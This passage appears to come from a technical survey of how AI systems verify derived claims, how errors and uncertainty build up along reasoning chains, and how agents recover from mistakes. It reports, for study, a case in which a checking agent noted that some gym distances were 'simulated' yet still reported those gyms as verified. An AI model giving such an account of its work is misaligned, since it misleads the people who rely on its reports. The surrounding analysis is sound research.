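A verifier that accepts 95% of right claims but also 80% of wrong ones raises the share of accepted claims that are right only from 0.80 to 0.83. This is because a verifier multiplies the odds that a claim is right by *a*/*b*. At *q* = 0.8 the odds start at 4 to 1, and with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2 they become 19 to 1. If *a* and *b* are equal, the verifier adds nothing. The table also shows that a verifier that works well on easy questions can leave many errors on hard ones, where the proposer is more often wrong.

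The rates *a* and *b* are averages, and *b* is likely to be worse when the same model proposes and checks inferences. Whatever led the model to propose a mistaken inference, perhaps a gap in its knowledge, may also lead it to accept that inference when checking. A value of *b* measured on mistakes from other sources could therefore be too optimistic.

Repeated attempts also lower the share of admitted claims that are right. If the proposer keeps resubmitting rejected claims in slightly different words, and the verifier judges each version independently, then with *b* = 0.2 a wrong claim has a 67% chance of being admitted at least once in five tries. For *q* = 0.8, the share that is right then falls from 0.95 to about 0.86. The drop should be smaller in practice because the verdicts won't be fully independent, but a system should still keep a record of the claims it has rejected.

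There is some direct evidence that verification helps. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 73.0% of the 534 FOLIO problems correctly with the verifier and 64.2% without it. These scores measure only final answers, though, and a wrong claim can enter the store without affecting the answer.

This happened in one of their own examples, which asks whether Allison has room for broccoli. Everyone at Luis's dinner party has room for dessert, anyone with room for dessert has room for broccoli, and Mauricia has no room for broccoli, so she is not at the party. The system still generated the claim that everyone there, "including Mauricia", has room for dessert. The answer about Allison didn't depend on this claim, so it was right and the example counts as a success. If the system had kept its store for a later question about Mauricia, it would have started from a false claim.

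A verifier can also judge every step correctly and still admit claims that contradict each other. The researchers removed two FOLIO problems about William Dickinson, a British politician. The premises state that he sat in the House of Commons, that he supported the Portland Whigs, and that nobody who supported them got a seat in Parliament. Both "he had a seat" and "he had no seat" follow, and the original answer key marked both as true. To catch this, the verifier has to check a new claim against the rest of the store as well as against the claim's premises.

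A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't record how doubtful a claim was, so some methods, such as ARES by You and colleagues, keep a probability for each claim. An agent faces the same choice between a verdict and a probability whenever it writes a conclusion to lasting memory.

### Working forwards from the sources

The formula takes *q* as given, but *q* depends on how the system looks for new claims. The system can start from the sources and see what follows, or start from a claim and look for support for it.

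*Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues, 2022) presents SCSearch, a forward system that tries to prove a given statement, the goal. Its step model takes two statements and generates a conclusion from them, without access to the goal. A second model uses the goal only to choose which pair to combine next. A third checks whether any new conclusion entails the goal, and the search stops when one does or after 20 steps.

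Hiding the goal from the step model, as SCSearch does, stops it from writing the desired conclusion when the premises don't support it. In a test on elementary science questions, three people judged 100 steps from SCSearch and 100 from a model that saw the goal and wrote the whole derivation at once. Without knowing which system had written each step, they found 82% of SCSearch's steps valid, compared with 65% of the other model's.

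The other model produced a claimed proof of every true goal, while SCSearch reached only about half of them. But when the researchers gave that model false goals, it wrote derivations for them with nearly the same confidence. Its derivations are therefore of little use as evidence that a goal is true, so SCSearch's lower success rate was probably a worthwhile tradeoff. The lower rate was also partly due to SCSearch's strict threshold for deciding that it had reached the goal.

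SCSearch has no verifier for individual steps. Everything the step model writes becomes available as a premise, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the right share is *q*, about 0.82. Bostrom and colleagues call one common error *indiscriminate unification*, in which the step model combines two statements that don't belong together. From "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" and a statement that "in a short amount of time" is similar to "rapidly", it concluded that earthquakes change the earth's surface rapidly. The conclusion is true, but the premises don't support it. Similarly, given the plant record and the safety rule but not the bulletin, the same kind of model might write D2, that the operator must inspect this pump every year, even though those two premises give no reason to believe it.

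The experiments also bear on the theorem's assumption that extra verified claims never hurt. In one version of the task, SCSearch received only the statements it needed. In another, the researchers added unrelated true statements to bring the total to 25, which gives 300 possible starting pairs. When the system tried pairs in order, its success rate fell from 34% to 5%, mostly because it ran out of steps. When it used the goal to choose pairs, the rate stayed about the same. So extra true claims can lower the success rate if the system has no good method of choosing among them. The drop is a failure of search and does not show that the step model reasoned worse.

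### Working backwards from a claim

*Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2026) works in the opposite direction. GPT-4o splits a claim into smaller ones and splits those again, until each is too simple to divide or the tree reaches a maximum depth. For example, "The hurricane affected Barbuda, Cuba and Haiti" becomes three claims. For each of the smallest claims, Bonsai retrieves the most relevant pieces of evidence, usually three to ten. A language model first scores the claim from a general summary, then adjusts the score as it reads each piece.

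To get a score for the original claim *H* from its parts *X* and *Y*, Bonsai assumes that *H* is true exactly when both parts are, and multiplies:

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*X* given *Y*) × *P*(*Y*),

where both probabilities also take account of the evidence. This is correct probability theory, but it makes detailed claims look bad. If every part scores 0.9, a claim with two parts gets 0.81 and a claim with five gets 0.59. A more detailed claim does have more ways to be wrong, so the low score is fair if the aim is to decide whether to admit it. It is a problem when Bonsai compares possible answers to a question, because a vague wrong answer can beat a precise right one.

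For questions about television episodes, where the answers differed in detail, Sanders and Van Durme averaged the scores instead. An average can hide a fatal weakness: three parts at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.73, although their product is 0.04. The best results came from showing GPT-4o all the parts and scores and letting it choose. This raised accuracy on science questions from 87.7% to 95.6%, but it put an unexplained judgment at the top of an otherwise transparent tree.

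High scores can also come from evidence that is merely on the same subject. One claim in the paper is that the Webb telescope will capture its first photons on its primary camera. Bonsai gave the claim 30% after finding an Ariane 6 rocket in the video. Finding the telescope in its deployed form raised the score to 70%, and finding the telescope's name on the rocket raised it to 80%. None of this evidence bears on which camera captures the first photons. The scoring makes sense for the test, which was to identify which of several statements went with the video, but a verifier that worked this way would admit almost any claim about the telescope.

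Bonsai splits claims by their grammar, so it would do little with D2, which is already a simple sentence. A backward system that searched for reasons would be more useful here. It would work out what has to be true for the operator to need yearly inspections, find the safety rule, and then search for evidence that this pump has no valve *now*. That search could lead straight to the maintenance log, whereas a forward system may stop once it has combined A and B.

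A system that starts from the conclusion may make up any claims it lacks to support it. *LogicGraph* (Wu et al.) analysed failed proofs and found that models often invented an intermediate claim to connect the premises to the conclusion they had to prove. For the pump, that claim might be "operators do not modify T-40 pumps". The system should look up such a claim and admit it only if a source supports it.

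### Models, code and proof checkers as verifiers

A second language model is the most flexible verifier because it can judge any claim that someone can put into words. Wu and colleagues compared such judges with human experts on the validity of single proof steps. Three model judges agreed with the experts on 77% to 87% of steps, even with a reference solution. In the alternative method, a language model translated each step into logical formulas, and Prover9, a program that proves theorems in formal logic, checked whether the step followed. This method agreed with the experts on 98% to 99% of steps without a reference solution.

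The advantage would probably shrink on ordinary documents, because the researchers generated the problems from logical formulas, which made the sentences unusually easy to translate back into logic.

A verifier's agreement with experts is also hard to convert into the rate at which it admits wrong steps. If 80% of the steps are right, a verifier that accepts everything agrees with the experts 80% of the time. One that agrees 87% of the time and accepts 95% of the right steps still accepts 45% of the wrong ones, so about 89% of the steps it accepts are right. Anyone choosing a verifier should ask for *b*, the share of wrong steps it accepts.

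Running code is a more reliable check than asking a model, but it can check fewer things. When Zhang and colleagues gave Cumulative Reasoning a Python interpreter, its accuracy on MATH was 72.2%, compared with 54.2% without code or hints. Some of that gain must come from the program doing the calculations as well as checking them. The interpreter only runs the calculation it receives. It can confirm the 558-minute total for *The Lord of the Rings*, but not that the three running times refer to the same kind of release. It can also confirm that 2015 is before 2017, but that comparison was not the doubtful part of D1.

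A proof checker checks every step of an argument against fixed rules. In Lean, the best-known current example, someone writes both a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks the proof. Checking a finished proof is routine, even though finding one can be extremely hard and no general procedure can decide for every statement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") whether it follows from given premises. For a proof in Lean, *b* is close to zero, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

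That guarantee applies to the formal statement, so someone still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original. Suppose a system translates the maker's bulletin as "for every *x*, if *x* is a T-40 pump built before 2017, then *x* has no shut-off valve". The checker will correctly accept D1. But the bulletin describes the pumps only as they left the factory, so the drift from B to B* now occurs in the translation, where fewer people will notice it.

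Translation can also leave out facts that every reader knows. One FOLIO problem states that the architect Zaha Hadid was born on 31 October 1950 and asks whether she was born in 1982. The formal system answered "unknown" because no premise stated that a person is born only once. Zhang and colleagues also mention the risk of translating "can fly" as *CanFly* in one premise and *Fly* in another, which breaks the connection between them. Errors like these make a verifier reject good claims, which wastes effort but doesn't put falsehoods in the store.

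This matters more now that machines write a growing share of mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. If a model supplies a Lean proof with its result, a mathematician no longer has to check the proof line by line, but does have to read the theorem and its definitions closely, because small conventions can change the meaning. In Lean, for example, 3 - 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that uses the wrong kind of number may have a correct proof and still differ from the one in the paper.

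### Refusing to combine sources

The strictest admission rule allows no derived claims. Wikipedia's no original research policy comes close. Editors may not analyse or combine sources in a way that "reaches or implies a conclusion not stated by the sources". The policy would exclude both D1 and D2, even if a photograph of the pump proved that nobody had fitted a valve.

The ban suits an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Readers don't know who wrote a sentence, and editors may lack the knowledge to judge an inference in a specialist field, but they can nearly always check whether a source states something. The ban also means that an error in an article should trace back to a source or a bad paraphrase, not to a chain of reasoning that somebody has to reconstruct.

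The policy makes an exception for simple calculations. Wikipedia's advice page on combining sources says that an editor may also report two countries' reactions to an event, each from a different source. Deciding that two sources use different names for the same thing is not always original research either. Applying these exceptions still takes judgment. For example, the total for the three films would probably pass as a simple calculation, even though it relies on an unstated assumption.

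Such a rule is very restrictive for an AI system. The system admits no derived claims, so *a* and *b* in the formula are both zero for them and their accuracy can't be calculated. The system could not tell the operator to inspect the pump. A workable compromise might be to apply the ban to claims that the system presents as coming from a source, and to admit derived claims only if they are labeled as derived and accompanied by their premises.

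The word "implies" in the policy covers conclusions that a text suggests without stating, which most verifiers miss. Wikipedia's *No original research/sandbox*, a draft of the rule, gives the example of a sentence stating that the United Nations aims to maintain peace but that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Sources could support both halves, and the sentence states no conclusion, but most readers will infer that the organisation has failed. Similarly, a system that obeyed the ban could list A, B and C, and most operators would conclude that the pump needs yearly inspection. Because that conclusion is not written down, no verifier can raise the question of the valve.

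## How uncertainty and error grow along a chain

A system that accepts derived claims has to track how doubtful they are, because each conclusion inherits some of the doubt about its premises. Probability theory gives an upper limit on how much doubt can build up, provided someone can supply the starting probabilities. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly errors build up in real AI systems, and the rate depends heavily on whether anything corrects them.

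### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

Suppose the system has a confidence of 0.98 in A (the plant record), 0.95 in B (the maker's bulletin) and 0.99 in C (the safety rule). Its confidence is 0.95 in the step to D1, that this pump has no shut-off valve, and 0.97 in the step to D2, that the operator must inspect the pump every year. The main doubt about the first step is that a mechanic may have fitted a valve later. The second step could be wrong if the rule has an exemption, perhaps for pumps on standby.

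If these five things are independent, the chance that all of them are right is their product:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.85.

None of the five numbers is below 0.95, yet there is a 15% chance that something in the derivation is wrong.

Independence is a strong assumption, since one careless clerk could have caused errors in several records. A rule that Adams and Levine state in a 1975 article on deductive inference does without it. They define the *uncertainty* of a claim as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a validly deduced conclusion is then never more than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This is because a valid conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Here the sum is

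0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.16,

so the derivation is sound with a probability of at least 0.84, however the errors depend on each other.

The rule covers deductions, and the step to D1 is not one. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* (Kyburg, 1996) shows that one can in principle move all the uncertainty of an inference into its premises, although Kyburg contends that people do not argue this way. Moving the uncertainty in the pump example means adding the premises "nobody fitted a valve later" (confidence 0.95) and "no exemption applies" (confidence 0.97).

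The figure of 0.84 is the worst case, in which no two errors occur together. In the best case, the errors overlap as much as possible, and the derivation is sound with probability 0.95, the confidence of its weakest part. The product lies between the two.

All these figures are for the derivation, and D2 itself can only be more likely, because it may be true even if the derivation fails. The clerk may have entered 2015 for a pump installed in 2014, which makes A false but doesn't affect the conclusion. Or a mechanic may have fitted a valve, but the plant's insurer also requires yearly inspections. In general,

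*P*(D2) = *P*(sound) + *P*(not sound) × *P*(D2 given not sound).

If D2 were true in 30% of the cases where the derivation fails, its probability would be about 0.89. That percentage is usually unknown, so the system can only put D2's probability between 0.84 and 1.

Exact probabilities for the premises of an argument usually give only a range for the probability of its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* calls the study of such limits "uncertainty propagation". Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* examines how the range widens as premises are added. A long argument can therefore leave the probability of its conclusion almost unconstrained, even if every premise has an exact probability.

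### Why a threshold for each claim is not enough

A system that accepts every claim above a threshold, say 0.8, and then treats it as established loses track of the uncertainty in that claim. D1 passes, at 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.88. If the next step treats D1 as certain, D2 scores 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.96, which is higher than D1's score because it leaves out the doubts about the record, the bulletin and the valve. After ten more steps of this kind, the newest conclusion would still look as safe as the first. Carrying the probabilities along, as ARES does, avoids this.

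Thresholds can fail even without a chain. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the *lottery paradox* in 1961. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. A system with a threshold of 0.99 would admit "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on for every ticket. Together these claims entail that no ticket will win, but one will. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a larger lottery would cause it again.

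This could easily happen with the pumps. Suppose a company has 200 old T-40 pumps, and an invoice shows that its mechanics fitted valves to ten of them but not which ten. For each pump, the claim that it has no valve has a probability of 0.95. If the system admits all 200 claims, its store entails that no pump has a valve, which contradicts the invoice in the same store.

In the *preface paradox*, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author reasonably believes every statement in her book, but also reasonably writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Someone writing a research report is in a similar position. If a report contains 300 claims, each with an independent 0.99 probability of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%, and the expected number of false ones is three. A reader who checks any one claim will probably find it correct, but a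 system that uses all 300 as premises will almost certainly use at least one that is false.

Adams and Levine point out that a conclusion's dependence on many premises is essential to the lottery paradox. Their sum rule also gives a rough limit on how uncertain the premises can be. To guarantee a conclusion a probability of at least 0.95, the uncertainties of its premises may total at most 0.05, which is an average of 0.025 each for two premises but only 0.001 each for fifty. The right threshold for a premise therefore depends on how many others will be used with it, and that number is usually unknown when the system admits the premise.

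A threshold still makes sense for a decision. The operator must either inspect the pump or not, and 0.85 may be enough to justify an inspection, since an unnecessary one costs little. But it is a mistake to reason afterwards as if the decision had removed the doubt.

### Weakest-link rules

A common shortcut is to give a conclusion the score of its least reliable premise. *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) builds a reasoning procedure around this rule. In the abduction phase, a language model proposes a hypothesis, which can score at most 0.35. In the deduction phase, an outside check compares the hypothesis with what the system has already established, and the maximum score rises to 0.75 if there is no contradiction. In the induction phase, an empirical test can raise the maximum to 1. The quality of the evidence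 sets a separate limit, from 0.70 for anecdotes to 0.99 for formal proofs. Someone or something outside the model must approve the final conclusion, so that the model can't gain confidence by citing its own earlier output.

The middle phase is not strictly deduction, because a claim can be consistent with everything the system knows without following from any of it. The ceilings are defaults that Gilda and Gilda chose, not measured frequencies.

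The procedure would handle the pump rather well, because it would give the system a clear reason to send someone to look at it. "Nobody fitted a valve later" would begin as a conjecture with a score of at most 0.35, and D1 and D2 could score no higher, however good the three sources were. An average would hide the low score, as it can with Bonsai's scores. In one of the paper's examples, the steps of an argument about the programming language Python score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, the last for a gross overgeneralisation. The weakest-link rule gives the whole argument 0.40.

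If those scores are probabilities, though, the sum rule guarantees only 0.20 for the argument, and the product is 0.32. The minimum is the most favourable figure that probability theory allows for a derivation, and it is correct only if the errors overlap as much as possible. With one very weak step the difference is tolerable. With many slightly weak steps it is not, as these figures for parts with a confidence of 0.99 each show:

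| Number of parts | Sum rule (worst case) | Product (independent) | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

The rule also does badly on the lottery paradox. It would give "none of the 200 pumps has a valve" a score of 0.95, although the invoice shows that ten of them do.

Gilda and Gilda give five conditions that any rule for combining scores should meet. For example, the order of the premises shouldn't matter, a stronger premise shouldn't weaken the conclusion, and no conclusion should score higher than its weakest premise. They argue that taking the minimum is the only suitable rule within a standard family of functions. But multiplication belongs to the same family and also meets the five conditions as they state them. The minimum is the only rule in the family that meets an extra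 requirement, that two premises with the same score give a conclusion with that score. This requirement is wrong for independent premises, since two premises at 0.9 are both true only 81% of the time.

Taking the minimum is appropriate in possibilistic logic, which Gilda and Gilda draw on. Degrees in that logic rank claims by how certain they are and don't measure how often such claims turn out true. A weakest-link score is therefore a good way to find the premise that most needs checking, but it doesn't give the probability that the conclusion is right.

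### A second source and a copied one

The sum, the product and the minimum all apply to premises that are all needed for a conclusion. A second source for the same premise, however, can make that premise more certain. In the basic formula of Gilda and Gilda's procedure, further evidence can never raise the score, but they include a variant in which reviews can reinforce each other.

Suppose a firm that services T-40 pumps has published its own bulletin, which also states that pumps built before 2017 left the factory without a valve. If each bulletin has a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, both are right with a probability of 0.9025 and both are wrong with a probability of 0.0025. They agree on a yes-or-no question, so one of these must be the case, and the probability that B is true rises to

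0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.997.

The chance that the derivation of D2 is sound goes up from 0.85 to 0.89.

If the service firm copied the maker's table, the two bulletins were bound to agree, so the second adds no evidence and the figure stays at 0.85. Even a 10% chance that the firm copied the table raises the remaining doubt about B from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

A system that searches the web will often find ten pages with the same table. If it treats them as independent, it will conclude that claim B is practically certain, when it has only one source and nine copies. The system has to find out where each page got its information, because counting web addresses doesn't show which pages are copies. Provenance polynomials, which are algebraic records of the sources behind a claim, can show when pages share a source.

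Inspecting the pump is more useful than collecting any number of further independent bulletins. Bulletins can confirm what left the factory, but only an inspection can rule out a valve fitted in 2019. The observation also shortens the chain, because it replaces A, B and the premise about later fittings. If the observation is 99% reliable, the derivation of D2 is sound with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.95.

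### How long a chain can get

Few chains are as short as this one. If every step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain of *H* steps contains no error with probability *p*ᴴ. To find the length at which this falls to a chosen success rate *s*, set *p*ᴴ = *s* and take logarithms:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call *H* the *horizon length*. For *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99 it is 68.97, so success falls below one half at 69 steps. Other values are:

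| Accuracy per step | Success falls below 50% at step | Success falls below 90% at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 106 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 1,054 |

Sinha and colleagues take an optimistic view of the formula. When accuracy is already high, *H* is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*) for a success rate of one half, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, a small gain on a test of single questions, extends the chain from 69 steps to 139. However, few people would use a system that fails half the time, and requiring a 90% success rate cuts the chain to less than a sixth of that length (last column).

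The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself, so any error ruins the result. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that because a model writes one word after another, each with some chance of a mistake, a long answer is almost bound to go wrong.

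How damaging this is depends on what counts as a step. At 99.9% accuracy per word, a 2,000-word answer would be free of errors only 14% of the time, but many wrong words do no harm, and the model may fix others a sentence later. For cumulative reasoning, it makes sense to count only the inferences that the final conclusion needs. The claim about Mauricia in the broccoli example was false, but the answer didn't depend on it.

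Researchers should also count the steps a task needs, not the steps an agent takes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. A simple task is therefore still short when an agent takes 50 actions on it because it keeps failing at one point. If researchers counted actions taken, they would find that long runs fail more often, partly because agents that get stuck take more actions.

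The same work casts doubt on the assumption that accuracy stays constant. In more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models, planning and memory failures became the main types of failure as tasks grew longer. Longer tasks therefore changed the mix of mistakes, as well as giving agents more chances to make them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which each step is very easy. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

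All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without a chain of thought, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain an error. The models made almost no mistakes when tested on lookup and addition separately, so the difficulty lay in keeping the total up to date while doing both.

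The researchers also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old error did not count again. Accuracy by this measure also fell as the run went on.

Models might do worse in longer conversations because of the length itself or because the conversation contains their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full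 of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

Larger models handled long tasks much better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors. A larger model can complete longer tasks because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with, but the mistakes it does make still lower its accuracy on later turns.

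Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before each answer kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, and the software removes the model's earlier thinking from the conversation, so the model starts each turn afresh. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

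Other remedies worked less well:

- Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect.
- When told to recheck the total in every turn, some models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and others made arithmetic errors while rechecking.
- A majority vote over many answers helped only slightly, perhaps because answers from one model share its errors, much like copies of one bulletin.
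- Deleting all but the most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only because the task needs nothing except the latest total. A research agent usually can't throw away its earlier findings.

Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, each with at least 80% success. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result would require about 99.99% accuracy per step. These models are from 2025, so the figures are useful mainly as evidence that the "doomed" argument used the wrong numbers.

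Curing self-conditioning doesn't necessarily stop an existing error from propagating. Self-conditioning makes new mistakes more likely, but an error can propagate without any new mistake. An agent that finds "T-40: yearly inspection" in its notes may think carefully about every later step and still be wrong about this pump. In the adding task, the model always had the words and the dictionary available, whereas a research agent has to decide to open the bulletin again.

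### Which part of the task fails

A single score for each turn cannot show which part of the turn went wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) therefore scores several parts of one task separately. At each of 400 steps, the model receives a record containing a code, two numbers and a random string. It must number the record, copy the code and the string, and add the two numbers. If the code has already appeared, it must report a duplicate instead. The main tests used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, in 20 runs.

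A formula with one constant *p* would not capture these results, because error rates differed between the parts and one of them rose along the chain. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its copying and adding stayed roughly stable. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of that increase comes from the design, because only late records could repeat something from 150 or 300 steps earlier. But the model also reported nonexistent duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

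Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter failed in all 20 runs, while copying and adding hardly changed. A list of the codes already seen, which was meant to help, reduced the errors with duplicates but also made the counter fail in every run. Giving an agent more material can improve one part of its work and damage another, and a single overall score might not show this.

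In the most instructive test, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's own earlier answer at about step 100, then let the model continue. The model propagated the error in all 20 runs by counting on from the wrong value. Each new count was one more than the last, so a verifier that checked only single steps would have found nothing wrong.

When an accurate reminder of the count appeared before every message, the model returned to the right value within two steps in all 20 runs. With the irrelevant text present, the counter failed within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. Neutral text of the same length didn't help. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, only eight stayed correct for the next five steps, and four of those went wrong again later.

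The counter is trivial information, and Serval tested one family of models on one artificial task. The reminders also came from a program that had the right answer. For a real agent, the hard part is finding a reliable source for whether the pump has a valve.

### Recovery from errors

The horizon formula treats the first error as the end. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a simple model in which a run can recover. At any moment the run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step:

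- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r*, fails for good with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated.

With *q* = 0.03, *b* = 0.05 and no recovery (*r* = 0), about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and only half of those are clean. With the same error rate but *r* = 0.25, about 60% have not failed, and nearly all of those are clean.

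The improvement is so large because a contaminated run can recover before it fails. The probability that it fails before it recovers is *b* / (*b* + *r*), which is 1 without recovery but only 1 in 6 when *r* is 0.25. Half the runs have then failed after about 150 steps, rather than about 44. Even with recovery, a long enough run will almost certainly fail as long as *q* and *b* are above zero.

Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They also studied two collections of failed runs, 95 in total, from six multi-agent systems. A language model read each run and recorded where the error began and what happened to it. The errors typically began early. In the larger collection, the median starting point was 18% of the way through the run.

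In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Going back to a saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after going back.

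We can't estimate *r* from these figures, because the collections contain only failed runs and by design leave out those in which an agent noticed a mistake and fixed it. The study also has no human check of the annotations, although in 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible, the recorded origin was within one step of the point that human annotators had called decisive. The study does show that an agent can find contradictory evidence without correcting its error, so a system that counts finding such evidence as a correction will overestimate its ability to recover.

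Recovery is possible when feedback is immediate. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, a program that edits code. With GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The drop could come from self-conditioning, but it may also occur because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

### When errors have to compound

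The claim that errors must compound is correct for a chain in which every step is necessary, nothing outside the chain can contradict it, and later steps rely on earlier results without checking them. A store of derived claims can come close to this. Once the system has admitted D1, it has little reason to check the bulletin again, and further conclusions from D1 will agree with it because they are derived from it. In the recovery model, *r* is then near zero, and the product and sum rules describe what happens quite well.

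The claim fails when the work is repeatedly checked against independent evidence. A programmer's mistake often causes a test to fail, and a wrong total may not match the bank statement. A system with a modest error rate per step can then complete very long tasks, provided that it acts on the evidence and also corrects whatever it has already built on its mistakes. More thinking can only partly replace such evidence, because it can reveal a bad inference but not a missing fact, such as a mechanic's visit in 2019.

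The chance of correcting an error can depend on which conclusion the system draws. If it wrongly concludes that a pump has no valve, the operator inspects the pump, sees the valve and can correct the record. If it wrongly concludes that the pump has a valve, the operator has no reason to inspect the pump, and the error may remain in the record for as long as the pump is in use.

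## Checking a chain step by step

Later steps rarely correct a mistake that is already in the store, so a verifier has to go back over the chain to find it. The simplest method is to show a language model the whole chain and ask which steps are wrong. The model often finds the original mistake but marks the steps that depend on it as correct.

### Why a judge approves what follows from a mistake

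You et al. tested this on ClaimTrees, a set of artificial chains whose steps each apply a rule such as "if I have SG, I can derive C6". They left one rule off the list of given rules, so the step that uses it has no support, and neither does anything after it. In one example, the chain derives SG with the missing rule, then uses SG to derive C6 with a listed rule. GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole chain, scored the first step 0 but the second 1.

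The second score is understandable because C6 follows from SG, and SG was in the text the model was reading. Similarly, a judge who checks only the last inference may approve D2 (the operator must inspect this pump every year) because it follows from D1 (this pump has no shut-off valve) and the safety rule, even if D1 is wrong.

An error is *native* if the step itself introduces it, for example through a miscalculation. A *propagated* error is a claim that follows correctly from a faulty earlier one. The judge's difficulty in ClaimTrees was with propagated errors. When the unsupported steps had no consequences, its F1 was at least 0.97. When they did, its F1 fell from 0.80 on chains of five steps to 0.39 on chains of 50. (These are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for sound steps and the F1 for unsound ones.)

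Many specialised verifiers don't try to judge propagated errors. A *process reward model* is trained to score the steps of a chain. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that the correctness of individual steps becomes "ill-defined" after the first error, so the labels apply to the chain up to a given point, and the task becomes finding the first error. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) develops a theory in which a verifier may output anything once the chain contains a faulty step.

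That is good enough for a maths solution that someone will redo from the first error onwards, but wasteful for a store of claims, because a claim written after the error may not depend on it. If D1 fails, the system should withdraw D2 but keep what it has since worked out about other equipment.

### Giving each step only its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, turn the chain into a derivation graph before checking it. Their method, PARC, has three stages:

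1. A language model identifies which earlier steps each step uses as premises.
2. The model checks each step for calculation errors on its own, and for logical errors against its premises alone.
3. A program follows the links and marks every valid step that has a faulty premise.

PARC calls the errors from the third stage "accumulation errors". They are the same as propagated errors, the term used from here on.

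The premises of a step must be enough to verify it, and removing any one of them must make it unverifiable. This closely resembles the minimal provenance of Lin and colleagues, with earlier steps in place of source sentences. In the pump example, PARC would link D1 to A and B, and D2 to D1 and C. If the model rejects D1 because a mechanic may have fitted a valve later, the program marks D2 without running the model again.

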